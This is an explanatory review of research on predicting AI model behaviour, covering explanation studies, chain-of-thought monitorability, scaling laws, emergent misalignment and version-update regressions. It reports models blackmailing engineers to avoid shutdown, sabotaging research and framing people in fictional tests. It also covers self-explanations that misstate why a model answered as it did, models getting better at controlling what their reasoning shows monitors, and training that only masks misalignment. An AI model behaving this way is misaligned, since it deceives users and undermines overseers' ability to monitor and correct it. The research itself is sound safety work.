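In studies with people, explanations have helped less than one might expect. Hase and Bansal measured how well people predicted models of text and tabular data before and after seeing explanations. One method, which explains a case by comparing it to a typical example, improved counterfactual predictions for both kinds of data. People's ratings of the explanations did not indicate how much the explanations helped them. For example, they rated a combination of several methods among the best, but it did not clearly improve their predictions.

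*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) gave participants a better chance to learn by letting them edit practice examples and see how the model's prediction and its explanation changed. On new examples, their predictions were still only slightly better than guessing, and access to explanations made no measurable difference. This was true even of linear models, which add up a weight for each word and which researchers often consider easy to interpret.

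Both studies are older than today's chatbots, whose explanations are much easier to read. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Each person saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. With the explanation, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

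The explanations helped most when they stated a rule that applied directly to the new question. The gain was largest, at six points, when the new question added facts to the original, and almost zero when language models wrote related questions. Sometimes an explanation turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. One participant read that carrying mail was less dangerous than certain other jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, but it did not. The study is too small to establish a two-point gain with any certainty. The jump in confidence is more worrying, because people who feel they understand a system may check it less.

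### Language models explaining themselves

The largest recent test used models as observers. Mayne and colleagues asked 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was about to leave, and to explain their answers. Most of the cases came from real datasets. The researchers paired each case with a similar one from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol, which gave 7,000 pairs. Five other models then predicted the original model's answer to the second case, with and without seeing its explanation for the first case.

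Explanations from all 18 models helped. The gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or an NSG of 11% to 37%. NSG varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. Some of the remaining error came from randomness in the models' answers. An observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question could have reached an NSG of only 77.8%, compared with the measured 35.6%.

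Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, even though the numbers were still equal. The stated principle therefore cannot have decided the answer, although it sounds reasonable. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

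These gains may not carry over to people, so a model observer's score is not an estimate of what a nurse would learn. Hong and Roth also used language models as observers, and their explanations helped these models more than they helped people: by about 15 percentage points on average for a stronger observer and 30 for a weaker one. On questions that people also answered, a model observer's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time.

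Evidence is mixed on whether a model explains itself better than another model could. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations had an NSG 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, which suggests that they contain a little information that other models lack. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained two small models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Mayne and colleagues compared explanations as models normally give them, whereas Karvonen and colleagues compared trained predictions, and training on the same experiments may have taught each model whatever the other could have known privately. Any advantage is small, as it was when models estimated their own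 chances of success.

Training models to explain themselves better is harder than training them to make predictions about themselves. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, models that learned to predict the effect of edits also improved on kinds of conversation they had not trained on. When models learned to write explanations, the explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they included confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour, and these were often wrong.

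### Written reasoning as an explanation

Before answering, many language models now write out a chain of thought, a series of steps that leads up to the answer. These chains have not been clearly better than explanations written afterwards for predicting a model's other answers, even though the model can use the chain to reach its answer. Chen and colleagues found no substantial advantage, and in Hong and Roth's tests explanations written afterwards did very slightly better.

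A model's written reasoning can be more useful for detecting misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading it can work far better than looking at actions and final answers alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends this monitoring as one safeguard among several, but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and that changes in how developers build models could make the reasoning less informative.

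The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Models can now solve harder problems without writing down the steps, and they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when told to do so. The technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some of these changes came faster than the institute expected.

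In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues found that models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could also reason better without writing. Some design changes also improved this ability. Later training by trial and reward, and training on text produced by other models, could increase a model's control over what it writes. Neither ability proves that a model is hiding anything, but a model that doesn't need to write down its reasoning can leave out the part that decided the answer, and the rest may still read like a complete account.

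These findings can go out of date within months. In March 2026, OpenAI called it good news that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning. Later that year, the company found that the reasoning of its new model Astra revealed less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Training can also make reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, did this in three models whose reasoning earlier training had made less informative, by adding a training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that carries more information about its output.

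### When the model changes after the explanation

In a standard simulation test, observers use an explanation of a model's current answer, M_t(x), to predict the same model's current answer to a related case, M_t(x′). The score measures how much the explanation helps with that prediction. It doesn't measure how much the explanation will help observers predict M_T(x′), the model's answer to the related case after more learning.

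Suppose the triage model relied heavily on age in March, and a nurse was given an explanation that correctly described this. By September the model has learned from more patients and relies mostly on how they arrived. A nurse without the explanation might correctly predict 70 of its next 100 answers, while a nurse who still uses the March explanation might predict only 64. The NSG would then be (0.64 − 0.70) / 0.30, or −0.20. The explanation was faithful in March, but it now makes the nurse's predictions worse. If it also raised her confidence, as explanations did in Hong and Roth's study, she may be slow to notice.

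To measure whether an explanation still holds after a model changes, researchers would have to keep the explanation and score it against later versions of the model. Testing each version with fresh explanations measures only how faithful that version's explanations are. Mayne and colleagues ran a preliminary test of this second kind on saved versions of the model Olmo 3 from different stages of training, and found that its explanations may become more faithful in the later stages. That could happen even if every explanation from an earlier stage had become useless.

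Experiments that change a supposed cause have the same limit. The parameter names misled one version of Gemma, and only a new experiment can show whether they mislead the next. Such experiments are affordable with a frozen model, since an investigation by Karvonen and colleagues costs about one or two dollars. A model that learns from every case is harder to test, because the 30 runs before an edit and the 30 after it may not test the same model. Researchers could experiment on a frozen copy, but the original would keep learning in the meantime.

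## Batch learning: what can be known about a model before, during and after training

A batch model's weights stop changing before anyone relies on it, so its users can study it in its final form. Its developers can forecast some of its properties before training and watch others develop during training, but they discover many of its behaviors only by testing the finished model.

### Before training: forecasting average error

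A large language model costs so much to train that developers want to know beforehand how well it will perform. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* lists this among its prediction problems. The observer has to predict the model's performance from the planned amount of compute, amount of training text and number of weights.

Researchers usually forecast a large model's performance by training a series of smaller models, measuring how they improve with size, and extending the trend. A formula for the trend is called a scaling law. It normally forecasts the loss, the model's average error on text it did not train on. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and its error is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The error is 2.30 if p is 10% and 1.61 if p is 20%.

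Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights. When there was enough training text, the loss followed a power law:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, where N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

N is the number of weights, leaving out those that only convert tokens into numbers. Each doubling of N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whatever the starting size. Putting three sizes into the formula gives these forecasts:

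| Weights | Forecast loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 2.30 | 10% |
| 15 billion | 1.93 | 14% |
| 150 billion | 1.62 | 20% |

Only the first row lies within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested. The other two assume that the trend continues. It can't continue forever, because the formula would eventually bring the loss down to zero, and no model can be certain of every next word. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore gives the basic law with a floor:

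L(C) = L_∞ + A·C^−α

C can be model size, data or computing. L_∞ is the loss that no amount of C will remove, and α determines how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as C grows. In language models α is often small, so a large increase in computing may bring only a modest improvement.

Scaling laws can also lead to bad decisions. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should use most additional computing to train larger models. Their exponents implied that with a hundred times as much computing, a model should be 29 times as large but train on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should grow at the same rate, or about tenfold each for the same increase in computing. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) blame the earlier advice for a generation of language models trained on too little text for their size.

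The later Chinchilla law also had errors. It has separate exponents for model size and the amount of training text. When Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted it in *Chinchilla Scaling*, the exponent for text rose from 0.285 to 0.366. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered data points from the original graph and found that the uncertainty about how model size should grow with computing was more than forty times wider than Hoffmann and colleagues had reported. Neither check changed the main advice, which is to increase model size and training text together.

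Much of the trouble comes from the small models, which are very sensitive to the settings developers choose before training. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million weights and tested the forecasts on one of 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could find no reliable law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256. Even then, small errors in the fit grew when the researchers extended the curve to larger models.

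### Why single abilities are harder to forecast

Users usually want to know whether a model can do a particular task, such as summarising a contract or spotting a drug interaction, and a lower average loss does not guarantee that it can. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance on 18 of them (39%) rose smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance sometimes got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend.

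Small changes in method could also reverse a result. For one question-answering task, which of two collections of training text looked better depended on whether researchers measured loss on web pages or on computer code. A test of common-sense questions produced an irregular curve in one group's experiments and a clean one in another's. Lourie, Hu and Cho relied on existing data and acknowledge that better methods may make such forecasts more reliable.

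Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size and design. A developer can therefore learn what a model will be able to do by studying one with the same loss that costs less to train. This helps less when a model will reach a lower loss than any so far, because nobody has yet seen what a model at that loss can do.

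Sudden jumps in ability are the hardest to forecast. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described tasks on which models below a certain size did little better than guessing, while larger ones did well. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that some of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. A model's skill can improve steadily while its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and counts as solved only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right half the time will solve about one problem in a thousand. At 80% accuracy per step it will solve 11% of them, and at 95% it will solve 60%.

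Where this explanation applies, a forecaster can measure accuracy per step in small models, extend that smoother curve and use it to predict the final score. The jump still matters to users, who usually need the whole answer to be right. A better metric also does not always remove the jump. Lourie, Hu and Cho cite work by Zhao and colleagues in which some improvements remained "stubbornly emergent", and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that performance on particular tasks is still hard to extrapolate even with carefully chosen metrics. A forecaster also has to know beforehand which ability to measure, so this method cannot predict an ability that nobody has thought of.

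### During training: smooth averages and abrupt changes

Developers can watch the loss fall during training. Kaplan and colleagues found that this curve also follows a power law after an initial period, so developers can use the early part to make a rough forecast of the rest. In their formula, the part of the loss that more training can still remove is about (2,100 / S)^0.76 after S steps. That is 0.31 after 10,000 steps and 0.05 after 100,000. If a run departs from its expected curve, something may have gone wrong.

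A smooth average can hide an abrupt change in what the model has learned. The best-known example is grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022. They trained small networks on arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, and held back some of the problems as a test. In one experiment the network got nearly all its training problems right within about a thousand steps but did badly on the test. It reached nearly perfect test accuracy only after close to a million steps. Someone who checked the test results halfway through would have concluded that the network had memorised its examples and would learn nothing more.

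Nanda and colleagues (2023) found out what happens inside such a network. They took one that had learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours and worked out its method from its weights. The network turned each number into an angle and combined the angles using standard rules of trigonometry, such as

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

Once the researchers knew the method, they could measure how much of the network's performance depended on it at every stage of training. The network first memorised the examples, then gradually built up the trigonometric method while its test results were still poor. The sudden improvement in test results came last, as the network shed what it had memorised. The change inside the network was therefore mostly gradual, and the right internal measurement would have given warning of the sudden improvement.

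However, Nanda and colleagues had to reverse-engineer a trained network that had already made the jump before they could find that measurement. It could give early warning in another run on the same kind of problem, but a developer watching for an unknown ability in a large language model wouldn't know what to measure. Researchers can at least save copies of a model during training and examine them later, once they know what to look for.

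Chance also affects what a model learns. Training usually starts from partly random weights and takes the examples in random order, both of which depend on a number called the random seed. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the seed. On the standard test, every copy got between 83.6% and 84.8% of answers right. But when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", the copies' accuracy at judging that it did not follow ranged from 0% to 66%.

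BERT is small and old by today's standards, and few developers could afford to train a leading model even twice to see how much its behaviour varies. Larger models may vary less. Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that the share of settings that came close to the best possible loss rose from 7.9% for models of 4 million weights to 28.1% for models of 134 million. But they varied the settings rather than the seed alone, and they measured loss, which would probably have differed little between the copies in McCoy and colleagues' experiment. A hospital that trained its triage model twice on the same records could likewise get two equally accurate models that fail on different patients.

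### After training: a system that stays the same

Once training ends and the weights are fixed, test results apply to the same system that people will use. If the hospital tests its frozen model on 1,000 randomly chosen patients and finds 30 errors, it can estimate the error rate at 3%, give or take about one percentage point. Barring drift or a change in stored notes, that estimate still holds next month. If the model gave a wrong answer to a set of notes, an engineer can enter the same notes again and look for the cause.

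Even when a model's weights are fixed, tests can't establish how it will behave on cases that nobody tried. The 1,000 patients may include no one with a rare disease, and a user may phrase a request to a language model in a way its testers didn't anticipate.

Fixed weights help interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. They can study one model for months, and others can repeat their measurements on the same weights.

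For years, the main obstacle was that individual neurons, the small units of a network, seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts. One neuron in an image model responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Many researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the concepts and studied that model instead.

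In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence about whether neurons can be interpreted. In the image model where they first studied the problem, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. With later improvements in network design, and the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of them are. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, believes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights.

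The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises the company's other evidence. Switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activity in a language model raised its loss by only 2.9%, and automatically written descriptions of neurons could be used to predict when the neurons would fire. The leading AI companies do not publish their models' designs, so nobody outside those companies knows whether these findings hold for their models, though the blogger expects at least some of them to.

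Other tools read out the concepts a model is using partway through its work. For instance, a model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas might represent "Texas" internally before it answers "Austin". Anthropic's Jacobian lens is a tool for finding such intermediate concepts. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version that finds them more reliably, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

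Finding a concept in a model does not show that it decided the answer, and the tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested did not help identify causes. Interpretability methods can now reveal a good deal about the parts of a frozen model and about some of the steps it takes. They are much weaker at explaining how these combine to produce a particular decision, which an observer would need to know to predict the next one.

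Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. The team now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The change at Anthropic suggests that its team does not expect to understand models fully in time for the ones it must deal with now. It is not evidence that full understanding is impossible, because Lindsey's reasons are largely about urgent needs.

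### Predicting what training will teach

For an observer, the main weakness of batch learning is that nobody can reliably predict what a model will learn from a given dataset. The problem is clearest in fine-tuning, where developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset, usually to change one aspect of its behaviour. The result can surprise them even though they know the starting model and every example they add.

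In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer did not mention. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. When the requests explained that the insecure code was for a class on computer security, fine-tuning on the same code did not have this effect. The effect of fine-tuning therefore depended on what the examples implied about whoever was answering, as well as on the answers themselves.

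Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and later work has found it in other models and with other data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Shifting the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty then lowered the rate to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method.

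*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also points out that two models with the same overall rate of misaligned behaviour may misbehave in entirely different ways. An observer who knew only that both scored 20% could not say which was more likely to deceive a user. The paper proposes a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of models' internal activity on test questions, made before any narrow fine-tuning, to partly predict how well aligned the answers to different questions would be afterwards. The study also found that fine-tuning shifted this activity in similar ways on the training examples and the test questions, which may help explain why misalignment spreads. Developers might use such a method to decide where to look for misalignment. But the researchers already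 knew what kind of failure they were studying, and a developer with a new dataset may not know which questions to ask.

Safety training often has the opposite problem, because good behaviour may not spread far enough. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), after some of the company's models had blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and used three such tests to measure how often it would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

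| Fine-tuning data | Amount (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with an AI that behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with an AI that also reasons about its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

Examples that gave reasons worked much better than those in the second row, even though each of the roughly 10,000 examples in that row showed an AI turning down almost exactly the temptation that the tests offered. The advice data did as well as the largest set of dilemmas with less than a twentieth of the text, although in these conversations a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. It also gave the best overall result on a broader audit of misaligned behaviour. The quality of the advice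 mattered greatly, since the rate rose to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

Training on cases like the tests also made a model look better behaved than it was. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, hardly ever resorted to blackmail in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training can make misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

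A model's earlier training also affects what it learns from safety training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different principles, then gave both the same safety fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values. Kutasov and colleagues likewise found that training on documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

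OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. Training on documents about misaligned AIs made a model less aligned in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents had described aligned or misaligned AIs. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, and their results don't show which difference matters, so another company would have to test the method on its own model to find out whether it works.

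Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies how training shapes Claude, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic had published *Teaching Claude Why* seven months earlier, so the successes in that study had not turned into a dependable method.

Failures are easier to reduce when researchers can already measure them well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The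 agents could try a method, measure the result and try again, so they did not need to predict what any dataset would teach.

That approach depends on having a good test for the problem, and Kutasov and colleagues say their own tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations. They also do not fully understand why their best methods work, which they say limits how well they can predict what those methods will do in new settings.

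## Version updates: how a better model can become harder to predict

By seeing what a frozen model gets right and wrong, users learn over months where they can rely on it and where they should check its output. When a developer replaces the model, users keep these expectations, some of which may now be wrong.

### What an update does to a user's knowledge

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy whether a discharged patient will return to hospital. After a year, she has found that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes new mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these mistakes, so she may keep trusting the software on elderly patients and make wrong decisions about them.

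A case that the old version gets right and the new version gets wrong is a negative flip. The reverse is a positive flip. A change in overall accuracy shows only the difference between the two. Suppose a hospital tests two versions of its triage model on the same 1,000 patients:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 130 | 70 | 200 |
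| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The new version fixes 130 of the old version's errors and makes 80 new ones, so accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. More than half of the new version's errors (80 of 150) are on patients that the old version got right.

Bansal and colleagues' compatibility score is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right:

C = 720 / 800 = 90%

The negative flip rate instead measures the share of answers lost in the update, and researchers calculate it in two ways. Dividing the 80 flips by the 800 cases that the old version got right gives 10%, which is 100% minus the compatibility score. Dividing them by all 1,000 cases gives 8%. Readers can't compare rates from different papers without knowing which total each paper uses.

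Suppose a nurse knows exactly which patients the old version got wrong. If she assumes that the new version will succeed and fail on the same patients, she will be mistaken about 210 of the 1,000. A colleague who has never seen either version and always predicts "right" will be mistaken about only 150. The nurse's knowledge still helps her decide when to rely on the model. If she relies on it only for patients the old version got right, 10% of those answers will be wrong, compared with 15% for a colleague who relies on every answer. Before the update, none of the answers she relied on were wrong.

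How much a user loses also depends on which cases they see. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) describes a doctor who specialises in facial moles and uses a system that detects skin cancer. An update raises the system's overall accuracy from 70% to 90% but lowers its accuracy on facial moles to 60%. The doctor may notice and stop trusting the system altogether, or she may miss the change and keep trusting it where it has become worse. Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible with a user if it preserves every right answer that the user relies on, and globally compatible if it preserves every right answer the old version gave. A developer with thousands of users can rarely find out what each of them relies on, so the global standard is easier to work with, even though few updates meet it completely.

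### An experiment with an updated teammate

In 2019 Bansal and colleagues tested whether a more accurate AI could make a human-AI team perform worse. They hired online workers to play a game of 150 rounds. In each round the worker saw an object, such as a blue square, and an AI called Marvin recommended whether to label it defective. The worker could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right label but earned nothing. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one.

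Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who accepted all its answers would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed. Its errors followed a simple rule, such as being wrong about blue squares. The correct labels were random, so nobody could learn to do the task without Marvin.

At round 75, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers, the rule behind its errors stayed the same. For others, the errors shrank to a subset of the old ones, for instance from all blue squares to only small blue squares, so there were no new errors to learn. For a third group, the update introduced errors on objects Marvin had previously labelled correctly.

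Teams did better after the compatible update. Teams whose updated Marvin made unfamiliar errors did worse than teams whose Marvin stayed at 80% accuracy, because the workers had to relearn its weaknesses. At 85% accuracy, accepting every recommendation would have earned a cent a round. The update therefore made the game easier for someone who knew nothing about Marvin, but it hurt workers who had learned the old rule and kept using it.

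The game shows how an update can do harm, but not how much harm it would do in a hospital. A real model's errors seldom follow a rule as simple as "blue squares", so its users know them less exactly and have less knowledge to lose in an update, though they may also take longer to notice a change. Unlike the workers in the game, doctors and nurses can often judge a case for themselves.

### Training a new version to keep old answers

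Ordinary retraining does not ensure that a model keeps its correct answers. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models to predict reoffending, death in hospital and failure to repay a loan, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second model ranked cases better in every comparison, but the compatibility score, the share of the first model's correct answers that the second also got right, ranged from 40% to 76%. The lowest score was for a model predicting deaths in hospital. A model trained on 200 examples may get many cases right by luck, so updates between better-trained models could be more compatible.

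They then added a term to the loss that training tries to reduce:

L_c = L(x, y, h₂) + λ · 1[h₁(x) = y] · L(x, y, h₂)

Here h₁ is the old model, h₂ is the new one, x is a case and y is its correct answer. The expression in square brackets is 1 if the old model got the case right and 0 if it didn't. The extra term therefore gives each case that the old model got right a weight of 1 + λ. With λ = 2, an error on such a case counts three times as much as the same error on any other.

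Raising λ puts more weight on keeping old answers and less on fixing old errors, so greater compatibility eventually lowers accuracy. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but later gains reduced it much more. They also tried training the new model to imitate the old model's predicted probabilities, which worked less well because the old model was less accurate and its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

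Martinez and colleagues gave extra weight to a particular user's cases. This improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average, and by more than 300% for one user, though some users did slightly worse than with the general method. The approach works only if a user's future cases resemble their past ones.

A developer could also leave the new model as it is and tell users what has changed. Bansal and colleagues point out that users would then need constant retraining if updates were frequent, and that some changes are too complicated to summarise.

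### Lost answers in language models

Companies often adapt a general language model to one task, such as summarising conversations, and repeat this when a new version of the general model comes out. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) measured how such updates changed the answers, using the flip rate over all cases. The table gives its results on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday language understanding, and adds the flip rate over the cases that the old version got right.

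| Update | Accuracy before and after | Flips, share of all cases | Flips, share of old right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | 72.7% → 72.9% | 10.3% | 14.1% |
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | 72.2% → 71.5% | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | 69.8% → 78.0% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | 32.4% → 69.8% | 2.5% | 7.6% |

Accuracy stayed almost the same between Llama 1 and Llama 2, but about one answer in ten went from right to wrong, and about as many went from wrong to right. Which update looks safest depends on whether right-to-wrong flips are counted as a share of all cases or of the old model's right answers. The move from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 has the lowest flip rate over all cases, partly because Phi 1 had few right answers to lose. As a share of the old model's right answers, more were lost in that move than in the move from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2.

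Echterhoff and colleagues also count changes from one wrong answer to another. A user who knows a model's usual errors may have found a workaround, and a new kind of error can make it useless even if accuracy stays the same.

MUSCLE aims to reduce flips by adding a further round of training after the update. Where the model being trained predicts the next token correctly, it learns to match the new version, and elsewhere it learns to match the old one. For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this cut flips on HellaSwag by 40% and raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%. Some of the cut probably came from the higher accuracy, since a model with fewer errors overall will usually have fewer new ones. The method did little when the old version was weak. On school mathematics, where Phi 1 got only 3.4% of problems right, it reduced Phi 1.5's flips by 2% and lowered its accuracy from 30% to 27%.

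Training a model to give answers that people prefer can also make some answers worse. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used other models to compare answers from a version of Mistral 7B before and after such training. GPT-4 Turbo rated the later answer worse for between 20% and 54% of questions, depending on the dataset and training method. One trained model avoided answering a harmless question about the toughest questions in the world, which it had previously answered well. Adding a penalty that pulls the model back towards its earlier version only where it seems to be getting worse reduced the rates to between 16% and 32%. These rates count answers rated worse, many of which may not have been wrong, so they are not comparable with the rates in the table.

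### Looking for warning signs

Users could cope with negative flips more easily if a signal warned them which answers to check. In August 2026, Sheng and Lu looked for one in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They studied five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, using models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They included a sixth update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, as an extreme case because the new version was so much stronger. For each update, the old and new versions answered the same questions from six tests, always choosing the most probable next token so that random sampling could not cause a flip.

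The simplest signal was the new version's confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer. Other signals compared the two versions, for instance by measuring the difference between the probabilities they assigned to the same text. Sheng and Lu first predicted flips from confidence alone, then checked whether adding another signal improved the prediction. In the table, the flip rate is the share of questions the old version got right that the new version got wrong. The AUROC measures how well confidence separated flips from answers that stayed right, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

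| Test | Flip rate across the five updates | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 25–29% | 0.82–0.85 |
| GPQA (harder multiple choice) | 29–47% | 0.65–0.74 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3–24% | 0.62–0.78 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 5–55% | 0.57–0.68 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10–25% | 0.42–0.80 |
| MBPP (programming) | 10–14% | 0.62–0.79 |

Some of these rates are very high. Mistral's update raised accuracy on the harder mathematics test by 1.8 percentage points, but the new version got 248 of the 449 questions wrong that the old version had answered correctly. The rates for GPQA need caution because the models scored little better than chance on it. Many of the old version's right answers were probably lucky guesses, which no user could have relied on.

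No signal worked best on every task. Confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions and usually good enough on school mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, comparing the two versions helped more often. On the MATH test, this comparison raised the AUROC by 0.06 to 0.08 for three of the five updates but made almost no difference for the other two. Sheng and Lu suggest that confidence works well when an answer is a single choice, and less well for programs, where one bad line can cause a failure even if the code is fluent and the model's confidence is high. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one.

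These tests also included only questions that the old version had answered correctly, and users often don't know which questions those are. When Sheng and Lu included all questions, the AUROC of confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Low confidence can indicate that an answer is likely to be wrong, but not whether the old version would have got it right.

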